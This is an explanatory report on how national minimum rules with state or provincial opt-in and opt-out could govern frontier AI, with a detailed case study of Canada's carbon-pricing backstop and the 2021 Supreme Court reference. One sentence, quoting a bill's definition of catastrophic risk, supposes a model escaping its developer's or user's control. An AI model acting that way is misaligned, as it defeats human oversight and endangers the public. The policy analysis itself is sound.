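# Federal backstops for frontier AI regulation: national minimum rules with provincial or state opt-in and opt-out

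## What a federal backstop is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

A federal backstop is a national rule that takes effect in a province or state only where that government's own rule is missing or falls short of a set benchmark. The best-known example is the carbon price that Canada's Parliament enacted in 2018 for provinces without an adequate price of their own. Lawmakers now face a similar problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies build these models, and people everywhere use them. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on them, but Congress has not. Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious federal bills in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the national government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

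### Who may make the law

In most unitary countries, the national legislature can pass laws on nearly any subject, including AI accidents. A federal constitution divides law-making power between the national government and the subnational governments (provinces, states or, in Germany, Länder), and neither level can take the other's powers by passing an ordinary statute. The American and Australian constitutions list the national legislature's powers and leave most of the rest to the states. Canada's lists powers for each level. Germany's leaves a subject to the Länder unless it assigns that subject to the federation.

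Both levels govern the same people at the same time, so their laws conflict. *The Law of Preemption* (2020), a guide from NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, explains that federal law prevails in such conflicts under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause. American lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. But the clause applies only to laws that are already valid. It gives the federal government no power to legislate, as the advocacy group A Better Balance explained in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017). None of these four constitutions mentions artificial intelligence. Drafters of a national AI rule must therefore base it on an older power, such as the power over interstate trade, and a company or province that dislikes the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

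*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors there. This bears on the moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, because the original text did not replace the state laws with federal rules. According to the legal research group LawAI, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law on AI. The Senate removed a ten-year version by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

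### One rule, several legal forms

Suppose a national legislature requires companies that train frontier models to report any serious AI accident to the government within 72 hours.

If a national 72-hour reporting deadline is a floor, a state may require the report within 24 hours but may not let companies wait a week. The legal scholar Buzbee (2009) describes floors as a partial form of preemption, since they rule out laxer state rules but allow stricter ones. If the deadline is a ceiling, the state may not require more than the national rule does, so its 24-hour law is preempted. In theory the state could still set a one-week deadline, but this would change nothing, because companies would still have to report to the national government within 72 hours. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice", because it leaves state regulators nothing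 to choose.

A savings clause expressly preserves state law, usually stricter state law. Without one, a state with a 24-hour deadline may have to wait for a judge to decide whether the federal legislature meant its 72-hour deadline as a minimum standard or as a rule that states can't make stricter.

Opt-in is a subnational government's choice to join, run or help enforce a scheme that would not otherwise involve it. For example, a state attorney general might sign up to receive accident reports and sue companies that file late. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills in Congress, had this kind of opt-in, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Opt-out is a subnational government's right to replace the national rule or depart from it. A state that opted out could have companies report accidents to its own office instead, by a deadline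 it set.

Many opt-outs depend on an equivalence test, which the central government uses to decide whether a subnational rule can replace the national one. Suppose a state's 96-hour deadline is looser than the national one, but its law also covers near misses and its fines are ten times higher. An official who compares deadlines will reject the state's law, while one who compares overall protection may well accept it, so a state's freedom to opt out depends heavily on how the test is worded. Some state AI laws already include a version of this test for deciding when federal standards can replace state ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, reports that California, New York and Illinois will let developers meet certain state duties by following federal standards, provided these are "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent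 than" the state's own.

### Four choices in any backstop

Someone has to choose the benchmark, which can either repeat the national rule word for word or specify a result and let each state decide how to achieve it. Carbon prices are easy to compare because they can be expressed in dollars per tonne, and reporting deadlines are nearly as easy. Safety plans are much harder to judge, because two competent officials could read the same plan for containing a dangerous model and disagree about whether it is good enough.

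The drafters must also decide what triggers the national rule. The trigger can be automatic, so that the 72-hour rule applies from the first day in any state without a law. Or a minister or agency can decide, state by state, which laws fall short. Discretion leaves room to negotiate, but it also lets a government treat its allies leniently or delay a dispute with a large province. A careful statute will also cover a state that passes a good law and then stops enforcing it.

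A national agency can run the scheme, or states can run it under supervision. Whoever runs it receives the reports, inspects the companies and takes them to court. In the United States, the anti-commandeering rule forbids Congress from ordering states to legislate or to administer a federal program. Congress can instead offer states money or other inducements to do the work, and have a federal agency do it where they decline.

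Last, the drafters decide whether stricter local rules survive. A state that meets the benchmark keeps its own law, which may well be tougher than the national one. It is less clear whether a state already under the national rule can later add its own requirement, such as a 24-hour deadline. If the legislature doesn't settle this in the statute, the courts will have to.

### Six designs

Legislatures have combined these choices in six ways that matter for frontier AI. In a true backstop, the national rule does not apply in any state whose own rule meets the benchmark, so only the state regulates companies there. Approved programs, common in American environmental law, start with federal regulation across the country. A state may then apply to a federal agency to run its own scheme in place of direct federal regulation, and the agency can take over again if the state runs the scheme badly.

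Under a floor with a savings clause, the national rule applies everywhere and states can add to it without applying for permission, so a company may have two regulators at once. A ceiling with a waiver forbids stricter state rules but lets the national government lift the ban for a particular state. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress chose the second approach for vehicle pollution in 1967, when it overrode state rules and allowed only California to seek a waiver.

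A right to deviate lets a subnational legislature depart from a central rule that would otherwise apply to it. The German constitution gives the Länder this right in certain fields, without federal approval. The treaties of the European Union, which is not a federal state but has much the same problem, give member states a narrower one. A Senate draft from September 2026 came close to a plain ceiling, which allows no exceptions. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft paired a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

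The designs give quite different results for the 72-hour rule.

| Design | State with no rule | State with a 24-hour rule | State with a one-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop proper | National rule applies | Only the state rule applies | National rule applies |
| Approved program | Federal agency enforces 72 hours | State runs its own scheme once the agency approves it | Agency refuses approval and enforces 72 hours |
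| Floor with savings clause | 72 hours | Both rules apply, so in practice 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Ceiling with waiver | 72 hours | 24 hours only if the centre grants a waiver | 72 hours |
| Right to deviate | 72 hours | 24 hours | One week, unless the right carries a minimum |
| Plain ceiling | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

### What frontier AI rules ask of developers

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and that other firms can build products on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so American legislators mostly use training compute as a proxy, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, and several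 laws impose the heavier duties only on those with large revenues.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing without meaningful human oversight what would be a serious crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user. European rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment.

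There is a fair amount of agreement on what developers should do about these risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and industry texts and finds four duties in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if needed), assess the risks of its models and take measures to reduce them. Most of the texts also require incident reports, though the deadlines differ. New York allows 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. The states differ more sharply on outside audits. Illinois requires them, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

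Opinion has moved fastest on the power to halt a model. CSIS, whose survey ran to June 2026, concluded that shutdown duties had lost support because none of the newer state bills it reviewed in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained one. By December, all three leading bills in Congress gave the government power to block a model. By then, a report commissioned by California's governor had also called for the state to have emergency shutdown powers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

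The advocacy group ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The state laws require developers to document and publish their practices. A state could therefore copy California's statute and pass an equivalence test based on publication, even if a developer there had a poor safety plan.

### The case for one rule and the case for many

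Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on an economic theory that would assign each subject to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Frontier AI is poorly suited to local control by that test. A state that regulates a developer lightly gains jobs and tax revenue, while most of the people an accident could hurt live elsewhere. Model development is also a national market with large economies of scale, and the federal government has expertise in weapons and national security that few states could match. Sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act made a simpler argument from the industry's side, that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

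Writers at the legal site Lawfare take the argument further, saying that one state's training requirements effectively apply in every state because a developer cannot split a training run between them. When California restricted pork sales based on how the sows were raised, by contrast, farmers could in principle raise some pigs to its standard and the rest as before. The argument is persuasive for rules about how to train a model or when to stop, but much weaker for most of the duties states have enacted so far, because a company can file a report in New York within 72 hours and in California within 15 days without changing the model.

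Supporters of local freedom worry more about a single national rule that is wrong and stays wrong. Buzbee argues against ceilings because agencies and legislatures are often slow, their information goes out of date, and industries capture their regulators. If one institution makes every decision, nobody else can correct it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues see states as places to pioneer policy, but also want states to work toward harmonized rules to limit the burden on developers. Three states legislated while Congress was still debating whether to stop them, which gives this side some support.

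Few people in this debate want only one level of government to act. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, asked Congress to set a strong federal floor instead of blocking state action. ARI would accept preemption only in the narrow area that a demanding federal law covers. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing before any state frontier law was in force, thought universal preemption was unnecessary for the time being and that Congress could sensibly start with transparency rules.

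These positions all assume that a central government can set a minimum for frontier AI and still leave the states a substantial role, as several environmental schemes have tried to do. But a mine or a power station sits inside one state, so it is clear which government's rules apply. A frontier developer may have its offices in one state, train its model in a second and sell it in all fifty on the same day. If a state opted out of the national rule, its decision would affect people far beyond its borders. The cases therefore need to show whether any constitution lets the central government hold every state to a minimum against such a risk, and whether an opt-out can survive when one state's failure endangers all the others.

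## Canada's carbon-pricing backstop from 2018 to today

Canada's Parliament created the carbon-pricing backstop in the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act of 2018. The Act let each province choose its own kind of carbon price as long as it met a national minimum. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act as constitutional in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021).

Parliament was responding to a coordination problem. Canada's emissions fell by only 3.8% between 2005 and 2016, against a target of 30% by 2030. Ontario's emissions fell over that period, but increases in Alberta and Saskatchewan offset most of the reduction, as Bankes, Leach and Olszynski recount in *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test*.

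### The Act and its benchmark

The federal government announced its approach to carbon pricing in October 2016 and promised a federal system as a backstop. Eight provinces and all three territories signed up that December. Manitoba joined in February 2018 but withdrew later that year, as did Ontario and Alberta. Saskatchewan had never joined. The government therefore needed a law that would work in provinces that objected to it.

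The Act sets two carbon prices. Part 1 is a charge on fuels such as gasoline and natural gas, based on the emissions each fuel produces when burned. Fuel companies pay the charge and pass it on to their customers. Part 2 is a price on emissions from large industrial facilities. The federal government must return the money from both to the province it came from, either to the provincial government or to people there. It sent most of the fuel charge back to households as rebates.

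Neither price applies in a province until the federal cabinet adds that province to a list in the Act. Cabinet decides separately for each price, so a province can be under one and not the other. Cabinet may list a province to ensure that carbon pricing applies broadly in Canada, at levels it "considers appropriate". In deciding, it must treat the stringency of the province's own pricing as the "primary factor". Because listing is discretionary, cabinet can also leave a province with a weak system off the list.

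The government judges stringency against a policy document called the benchmark. Its central requirement is a minimum price per tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. *The federal carbon pollution pricing benchmark* gives the original path as $20 in 2019, rising by $10 a year to $50 in 2022 (all prices are in Canadian dollars). In 2021 the government added increases of $15 a year from 2023, which would have brought the price to $170 in 2030.

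The 2021 version also closed some loopholes. A provincial system had to cover the same share of the province's emissions as the federal system would have. Provinces could no longer cancel out the price with instant rebates or matching cuts in fuel taxes. Cap-and-trade systems, which limit total emissions and let companies trade allowances, have no fixed price to compare, so their caps had to be no higher than the emissions that a model predicted under the federal price.

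### What a large emitter pays

If a cement plant or steel mill paid the full price on every tonne, it might move to a country without a carbon price and emit just as much there, which economists call carbon leakage. Part 2's output-based pricing system is meant to prevent this. Each facility gets an emissions limit that depends on how much it produces, and it pays only for emissions above the limit. A facility that stays below its limit earns credits it can save or sell. The federal system covers facilities that have emitted more than 50,000 tonnes in any year since 2014 and that carry out one of 38 listed activities.

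Bankes and colleagues give the example of a Saskatchewan power station in 2021, when the carbon price was $40 a tonne. The station emits one tonne per megawatt-hour of electricity and pays only for emissions above its limit of 0.622 tonnes. It therefore pays for 0.378 tonnes, or $15.12 per megawatt-hour, instead of the $40 it would pay if all its emissions were priced.

The station still has the same incentive to cut emissions as under the full price, because each tonne it avoids saves $40. A cleaner station that emitted 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour would be 0.122 tonnes under the limit and would earn credits worth $4.88 per megawatt-hour, if it could sell them at the full price.

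A facility that emits more than its limit can either pay the government the official "headline" price or hand in credits bought from someone else. It will buy credits if they cost less than the headline price.

### What the provinces chose

Three provinces had carbon prices long before the Act. Alberta began pricing emissions from heavy industry in 2007. Quebec introduced a levy the same year and replaced it in 2013 with a cap-and-trade system, which it now shares with California. British Columbia put a tax on emissions across its economy in 2008. The federal benchmark let all three keep the kind of system they had.

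Yukon, Nunavut and Prince Edward Island opted in to the federal industrial system, which saved them from designing and running their own for a handful of facilities. The federal government imposed the fuel charge on Ontario, Manitoba and Saskatchewan in 2019, and on Alberta in 2020 after a new provincial government repealed Alberta's consumer carbon tax. Saskatchewan priced most of its large industrial emitters itself, and the federal system covered only the province's power stations and natural gas pipelines.

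Governments that asked for the federal industrial system also got better terms. According to the Government of Canada's *Industrial carbon pricing in Canada*, the governments of Yukon, Nunavut and Prince Edward Island receive the industrial proceeds directly. For Manitoba, New Brunswick, Ontario and Saskatchewan, the proceeds go through a federal fund that pays for cleaner industry and electricity. Of these four provinces, all except Manitoba have since moved to their own industrial systems, so provinces have been able to leave the federal system as well as join it.

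The result is ten separate systems for large industry, which the Government of Canada's *Driving effective carbon markets in Canada* lists as follows.

| System for large industry | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Provincial output-based pricing | Alberta, British Columbia, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, Nova Scotia, Ontario, Saskatchewan |
| Federal output-based pricing | Manitoba, Nunavut, Prince Edward Island, Yukon |
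| Cap-and-trade | Quebec |
| Tax with rebates | Northwest Territories |

### Whether provincial systems were equivalent

Carbon prices are hard to compare across provinces because most provincial systems have both a headline price and a credit price, and the benchmark directly fixed only the headline price. The credit price depends on how many credits the province's rules create. A province with generous emissions limits will have many facilities selling credits and few needing to buy them.

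Credits in Alberta recently traded at $30 to $40 a tonne, roughly 60% below the headline price, according to 2026 committee testimony published on openparliament.ca. A plant there that exceeded its emissions limit by one tonne could buy a credit for about $35 instead of paying the headline price of $95. Cutting that tonne would therefore save the plant only about $35, so an investment that cost $60 per tonne avoided would lose money.

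The federal government had expected this problem and tried to detect it with a "net demand" test, which requires a province to show that, at the minimum price, facilities will need more credits each year than the system supplies. In 2022 federal officials ran this forecast for every year to 2030, relying mainly on modelling and taking only limited account of credits that companies had saved from earlier years. The stock of saved credits has since grown large in some provinces and pushed prices down.

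Outsiders have struggled to check the results. Only Quebec publishes full data on prices and trades. Private firms produce estimates for Alberta, and the other provinces offer little or nothing. A witness told a House of Commons committee in April 2026 that some facilities have confidential emissions standards. When the federal government opened a consultation on the benchmark in December 2025, it was still asking whether to publish the details of its assessments.

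An independent review in 2020–21 had already found significant differences in how strict and effective the provincial systems were. The 2021 benchmark was supposed to fix this, but provinces passed the equivalence test without having equivalent prices. Rivers (2026), in *One Federation, Many Prices*, argues that the benchmark failed because its demand test is "subjective and opaque", and that the results still differ from province to province. Rivers would replace the test's forecast with a minimum price for credits, which anyone could check against actual trades. The law firm Torys reports that the federal government acknowledged in its 2025 budget that the benchmark was not working as intended.

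In the consultation, the government proposed a stricter forecast that would count saved credits and might require a margin of extra demand. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research organization, called it critical to get these changes right, because the benchmark determines whether a provincial system counts as equivalent to the federal one. The government also asked for views on programs that return a facility's carbon payments to it to spend on cleaner equipment. It considers these programs a breach of the current benchmark but was open to allowing some version of them.

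### The end of the consumer charge

The federal government made the first major exception to the carbon price in October 2023, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended the fuel charge on home heating oil for three years. The exemption applied wherever the federal charge did, but heating oil is most common in the Atlantic provinces. Most homes in Saskatchewan and Alberta use natural gas, and their owners kept paying the charge. Under the benchmark, provinces were not supposed to weaken the price with rebates or tax cuts, yet the exemption removed it from one of the most carbon-intensive heating fuels.

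Saskatchewan demanded the same treatment for natural gas. When the federal government refused, the province had its publicly owned gas utility stop collecting the charge on home heating from January 2024, and it did not pay the federal government the amount owed. The federal tax agency tried to collect the debt from the province's bank account that summer, and Saskatchewan went to court to stop it. The backstop was supposed to work without provincial cooperation, but in this case it relied on a company owned by the province to collect the charge.

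The dispute soon lost most of its importance. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, cut the fuel charge from $80 a tonne to zero on April 1, the same day British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax. He later introduced a bill to repeal the federal charge.

Ending the charge also left a gap in the industrial benchmark. Provinces had to cover the same share of emissions as the federal system would, and the drafters had assumed that the fuel charge would apply to any facility too small for the industrial system. Without the charge, those facilities paid nothing, and the government had to decide again which of them provinces had to cover. Because the benchmark was based on the federal system, cutting that system also lowered the standard for provinces.

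### Alberta's freeze and the new national price

In May 2025, Alberta froze its industrial carbon price at $95 per tonne. That matched the national minimum for 2025, but the minimum was due to rise to $110 in 2026, so Alberta would fall short from January. In its 2025 budget, the federal government promised to apply the backstop "promptly and transparently" to any province below the benchmark.

Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, reached a wider deal that November, in a memorandum of understanding that covered carbon pricing, electricity and a new oil pipeline. The federal government would suspend its clean electricity regulations in Alberta in exchange for an extension of the province's industrial carbon pricing, according to the National Post's *Read the full text of the MOU* (2025). The two governments also agreed that the effective price of credits, meaning what they cost in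 practice, would be at least $130.

They settled the details on May 15, 2026. The law firm Blakes reports that the headline price will be $100 from 2027 to 2029 and $115 in 2030, and that the new price path will apply across Canada. The federal government changed the national price path on its website to match, effective the same day. The following week, Carney promised to consult the other provinces on the benchmark, although the news site paNOW reported that the government had already "quietly updated" the prices.

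| Year | Minimum price under the 2021 path | Minimum price since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $110 | $95 |
| 2027 | $125 | $100 |
| 2028 | $140 | $100 |
| 2029 | $155 | $100 |
| 2030 | $170 | $115 |
| 2035 | not set | $130 |
| 2040 | not set | $140 |

The change brought Alberta back into compliance without requiring it to raise its price in 2026. EY (2026) noted in June that the federal government accepted that Alberta's system met its requirements, so the federal system did not apply there.

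In return, Alberta agreed to a minimum price for its credits from 2030, according to Blakes. This addresses the weakness that the demand test missed. Michael Bernstein, head of the policy group Clean Prosperity, told the radio station CJME that the agreement was "a material improvement over the status quo", though its near-term climate benefits would be modest.

Observers disagree somewhat about whether Alberta received special treatment. The energy consultancy GLJ points out that the federal government had already planned to review the benchmark in 2026, and that the two governments had agreed to negotiate before Alberta's price fell below the minimum. Dave Sawyer, an economist at the Canadian Climate Institute, worried about setting a precedent for each province to negotiate its own exception. When the scheduled price for 2026 was still $110, he told Canada's National Observer that politics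 was "circumventing the technical process a little bit" (*New era for industrial carbon pricing in the works*). In the end, the other provinces all got Alberta's lower price, so they didn't need to negotiate.

### The scheme in late 2026

The Act and the minimum price for industry are still in force. The federal industrial system still applies in Manitoba, Prince Edward Island, Yukon and Nunavut. As of late October, the government had published only the new price path and had promised the rest of the benchmark for later in 2026. Blakes expected amendments to the Act before the end of the year. Federal approvals of the provincial systems run to at least the end of 2026, so the next round of assessments will have to use rules that provinces had not seen in full by late October.

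Governments are also discussing whether to link their carbon markets, which would let a company use credits from one province in another. A working group with members from every province and territory first met in October, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group* (2026). Linking would make the differences between provinces matter more, because a province with cheap credits could undercut the price everywhere else.

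The lower price has also caused trouble with the European Union, which charges importers for the carbon in certain goods and gives credit for a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Beer (2026) reports in *Carbon Border Tax Tiff Could Undercut Canada-EU Alliance* that Canada wants an exemption, which would accommodate its decisions to weaken and delay Alberta's price. Canadian exporters may therefore face a second equivalence test, run by EU officials who have no reason to make a deal with Alberta.

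### The effect on emissions

The scheme's effect on emissions is hard to estimate because national totals also reflect economic growth, other regulations and the closure of coal plants, and the industrial systems cover only about a third of Canada's emissions. The federal government says industrial pricing has led to considerable decarbonization. In Alberta, at least, the low price of credits suggests a smaller effect than the headline price would imply.

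IISD (2026), a research institute, modelled two carbon prices, one that stays at $130 after 2030 and one that climbs to $380 by 2040. Under the rising price, annual emissions would be 73 million tonnes lower in 2035 and 108 million tonnes lower in 2040, which is nearly as much as all of Canada's road transport emits. Both scenarios assume that companies actually pay these prices, but companies in Alberta do not pay them today. The Canadian Climate Institute concluded that the Alberta agreement would do little to reduce national emissions, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026).

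In early December, Carney said that Canada would miss Trudeau's climate targets and was on track to cut emissions by about a quarter (Mongabay, *Carney concedes Canada will miss climate targets, shifts to investment-led plan*, 2026). Trudeau's target for 2030 was a cut of 40 to 45% from 2005 levels. Carbon pricing was one policy among many, and Carney has dropped or weakened several of the others, so the miss does not prove that the backstop failed.

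### How exceptions weakened the floor

The backstop at first put a carbon price in every province, including four whose governments opposed the federal plan. Provincial court challenges failed to overturn it, but the federal government later weakened it by exempting heating oil, ending the consumer charge and lowering the industrial price to suit Alberta.

Under this design, cabinet could choose not to list Alberta and could rewrite the benchmark without a vote in Parliament. A province that wanted a lower price therefore had good reason to hold out for a deal, especially if the federal government wanted something else from it, such as support for a pipeline. If the Act had required cabinet to list any province below the minimum, Carney would have had to ask Parliament to change the law before making the same offer. A determined majority government could still have passed the change, but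 only after a public debate.

A stricter law might also have been less likely to survive. The Conservative opposition campaigned in 2025 on repealing the industrial backstop along with the consumer charge. By compromising, Carney kept a national minimum in place and got Alberta to agree to a price path to 2040. This is a reasonable defence of the deal, but it depends on future Alberta premiers honouring the agreement and on a federal government willing to enforce it.

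Quebec's provincial cap-and-trade system outlasted the federal fuel charge and still covers fuel for cars and homes as well as industry. Ontario cancelled its own cap-and-trade system in 2018, which left the federal charge as the only carbon price on consumer fuels there. When the federal government set that charge to zero, Ontario drivers stopped paying a carbon price.

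## How Canada's Supreme Court tested the carbon-pricing backstop

Everyone in the carbon-pricing litigation agreed that Canada's Parliament could act on climate change. It can ban pollution under its criminal law power, for example. But Bankes and colleagues explain that the carbon-pricing Act was intricate regulation that did not fit comfortably under any listed federal power, so the federal government defended it under the national concern doctrine.

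The national concern doctrine lets Parliament legislate on a matter that concerns the whole country and is distinct from provincial matters. It comes from the opening of section 91 of the Constitution Act, 1867, which lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on subjects that the constitution does not assign to the provinces. Judges have used the doctrine sparingly because once a court recognizes a matter of national concern, Parliament keeps power over it permanently.

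### Crown Zellerbach and the earlier cases

The modern test dates from *R v Crown Zellerbach* (1988). A logging company had dumped wood waste in British Columbia's waters off Vancouver Island without the permit that a federal law required. The Supreme Court upheld the federal law by 4 to 3. Justice Gerald Le Dain held that a matter of national concern must have a "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that clearly separates it from provincial matters. To decide whether it does, a court should consider how one province's failure to control its part of the problem would affect people elsewhere, which lawyers call the provincial inability test.

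Le Dain gave Parliament power over a narrow matter, the control of marine pollution through a ban on dumping at sea. Justice Gérard La Forest, who dissented, pointed out that pollution also reaches the sea through rivers and the air.

The test was meant to limit a federal power that had worried judges for a century. In 1882 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, upheld a national temperance law on reasoning that seemed to set no limit on Parliament's power. Lord Watson warned in 1896 that loose use of the doctrine "would practically destroy the autonomy of the provinces". Judges later held that an industry does not become a federal subject just by growing large, and for some decades they let Parliament use the power only in emergencies. The Privy Council dropped the emergency requirement in 1946. Over the following decades, Canadian courts accepted few matters of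 national concern beyond aeronautics, the national capital region and atomic energy.

Courts also rejected some subjects. In its 2021 judgment, the Supreme Court of Canada recounts Justice Jean Beetz's 1976 explanation of why Parliament could not claim power over "inflation" as a subject. Inflation covers many subjects, including wages, prices, profits and public spending, and many of them belong to the provinces. If Parliament had permanent power over all of them, the provinces would have little left to do. In 1980 the Court held that the brewing and labelling of beer failed the provincial inability test, because the provinces had the power to solve the whole problem themselves.

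### The split in the appeal courts

Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta each asked their court of appeal whether the carbon-pricing Act was constitutional. Canadians call this kind of case a reference. The three courts disagreed, in large part because they described the Act's subject differently.

| Court of appeal | Result | The Act's subject, in the main opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, 2019 | Valid, 3–2 | Minimum national standards of price stringency for emissions |
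| Ontario, 2019 | Valid, 4–1 | Minimum national standards to reduce emissions |
| Alberta, 2020 | Invalid, 4–1 | "At a minimum", the regulation of emissions |

A power to regulate emissions would affect most of a province's economy, so the Alberta majority readily found it too broad. They stressed that the constitution gives provinces control over developing their natural resources, including the right to weigh the environment against the economy. They also thought the national concern doctrine could never apply to a subject that falls under a specific provincial power, such as the power over natural resources.

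The dissenting judges in Saskatchewan and Ontario disputed the claim of provincial inability. They argued that any province could put a price on carbon, and that some disagreed with the policy. Justice Grant Huscroft of Ontario added that a government could turn any subject into a matter of national concern by putting the word "national" in front of it.

The Supreme Court heard the three cases together and upheld the Act on March 25, 2021. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote for six of the nine judges.

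### What the Act was about

A Canadian court first works out what a law is really about, its "pith and substance", and then asks which government has power over that subject. Wagner rejected the broad descriptions used in Alberta and Ontario and chose one close to Saskatchewan's: "establishing minimum national standards of GHG [greenhouse gas] price stringency to reduce GHG emissions". Stringency means, roughly, how demanding a carbon price is.

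Chief Justice Wagner relied on the Act's title and preamble, on what ministers and officials told Parliament, and on the Act's legal effects. The preamble describes the harm that could follow if some provinces had weak carbon prices or none. The Act leaves a factory free to choose how it operates, so long as it pays for its emissions.

The Alberta majority had said that the law's true subject was emissions and that the carbon price was merely a means of cutting them. Wagner answered that judges may include the means when describing a law's subject if it is central to what Parliament was trying to do, and that the Court had done so with ocean dumping in *Crown Zellerbach*. The precedent supports him. His approach also gives drafters of federal laws considerable influence over whether those laws survive, since a carefully limited statute has a narrower subject to defend.

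Defining the subject narrowly still left a problem, because judges had described Parliament's power over matters of national concern as exclusive. If only Parliament could legislate on how stringent carbon prices must be, Quebec's cap-and-trade system might be invalid, and the federal government would have no provincial systems to accept in place of its own.

Wagner solved this with the double aspect doctrine, which lets both levels of government regulate the same situation from different perspectives. A province can price emissions as part of running its own economy, while Parliament sets a minimum to protect the whole country. If the two laws conflict, the federal one prevails. Wagner acknowledged in paragraph 129 that a national minimum backed by federal law will always create this kind of overlap. Without the doctrine, a backstop probably could not rest on the national concern power.

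### The threshold question

Wagner then reorganized the *Crown Zellerbach* test into three steps. First, the federal government must show that the matter is important enough to the country as a whole to deserve consideration. Wagner called this a "common-sense inquiry", but the government must support its claim with evidence.

All the parties accepted that climate change is a grave threat, but the matter before the Court was minimum carbon prices. Wagner found a consensus in Canada and abroad that carbon pricing is integral to reducing emissions, and the Act easily passed the Court's test on this point.

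The matter does not have to be historically new. Wagner gave the example of uranium mining, which looks like a local industry under provincial control. It became a national concern because of its safety and security risks, particularly the risk of catastrophic harm across provincial borders.

### Distinctiveness

At the second step, the matter must be specific, identifiable and "qualitatively different" from provincial concerns. The University of Alberta's Centre for Constitutional Studies lists three considerations. The most important is whether the matter is mainly extraprovincial and international in its nature and effects. Courts can also look at related international agreements. Finally, the federal government must be doing something different from the provinces.

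The case for greenhouse gases was strong on the first two. They are precisely identifiable pollutants, they spread around the world wherever they are emitted, and the Paris Agreement treats them as an international problem. Wagner did not treat the agreement as a source of federal power, because Parliament does not gain authority over a provincial subject when Canada signs a treaty about it.

On the third, he pointed out that pricing is a different kind of measure from rules about buildings, vehicles or power stations, and that the Act did not duplicate provincial pricing systems. The federal government's basic role under the Act was to judge those systems by their results and fill the gaps, which no province could do for the whole country.

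### Provincial inability and grave harm

*Crown Zellerbach* had treated provincial inability as one factor to consider. Wagner made it a requirement, with three parts that the federal government must prove.

First, the provinces must be constitutionally unable to pass the law, whether alone or together. They could have agreed on a common carbon price, but any of them could later have withdrawn, because a provincial legislature can't bind its successors or legislate for other provinces.

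Second, one province's absence must jeopardize the scheme in the others. Bankes and colleagues regard paragraphs 184 and 185, which address this point, as among the most important in the judgment. Wagner cited provincial figures to show the problem that had prompted the Act. Between 2005 and 2016, emissions fell by 22% in Ontario, 11% in Quebec and 5.1% in British Columbia, but rose by 14% in Alberta and 10.7% in Saskatchewan. Together, the three provinces that challenged the Act produced more than two-thirds of Canada's emissions, so a voluntary agreement without them would have achieved little.

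Third, a province's failure to act must have grave consequences outside its borders. Wagner called this a high bar. A serious risk of future harm to human life, health or the environment can meet it. "Mere inefficiency or additional financial costs" from overlapping laws cannot meet it, so the expense to companies of following ten sets of provincial rules would not be enough to justify a federal law on this basis.

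The provinces raised a serious objection that even if climate change as a whole was grave, no one could measure the harm that Saskatchewan's emissions alone did to Nova Scotia. Wagner replied that every province's emissions are measurable and contribute to the problem, and that every emitter in the world could make the same excuse. He cited American, Dutch and Australian courts that had rejected similar arguments.

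His reply holds up as an account of how climate change happens, but it makes the requirement easier to meet than it sounds. In the atomic energy cases, a single accident in one province could devastate another. In the carbon case, the grave harm came from everyone's emissions together, and one province's failure counted because it added to them and weakened Canada's position in international negotiations. The requirement therefore covers harm that a province only contributes to, as well as harm that could come from one province alone.

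Wagner's list of earlier examples is looser still. It includes the risk of a nuclear disaster, the isolation of northern communities if Parliament had no power over aviation, and the harm to all Canadians of being without a suitable national capital. Most people would consider the last far less serious than a nuclear accident.

### The effect on provincial power

A matter that meets the earlier requirements can still fail at the third step, where the Court weighs the intrusion on provincial autonomy against the harm to other interests if Parliament could not act. The Court recognizes the matter only if the harm outweighs the intrusion.

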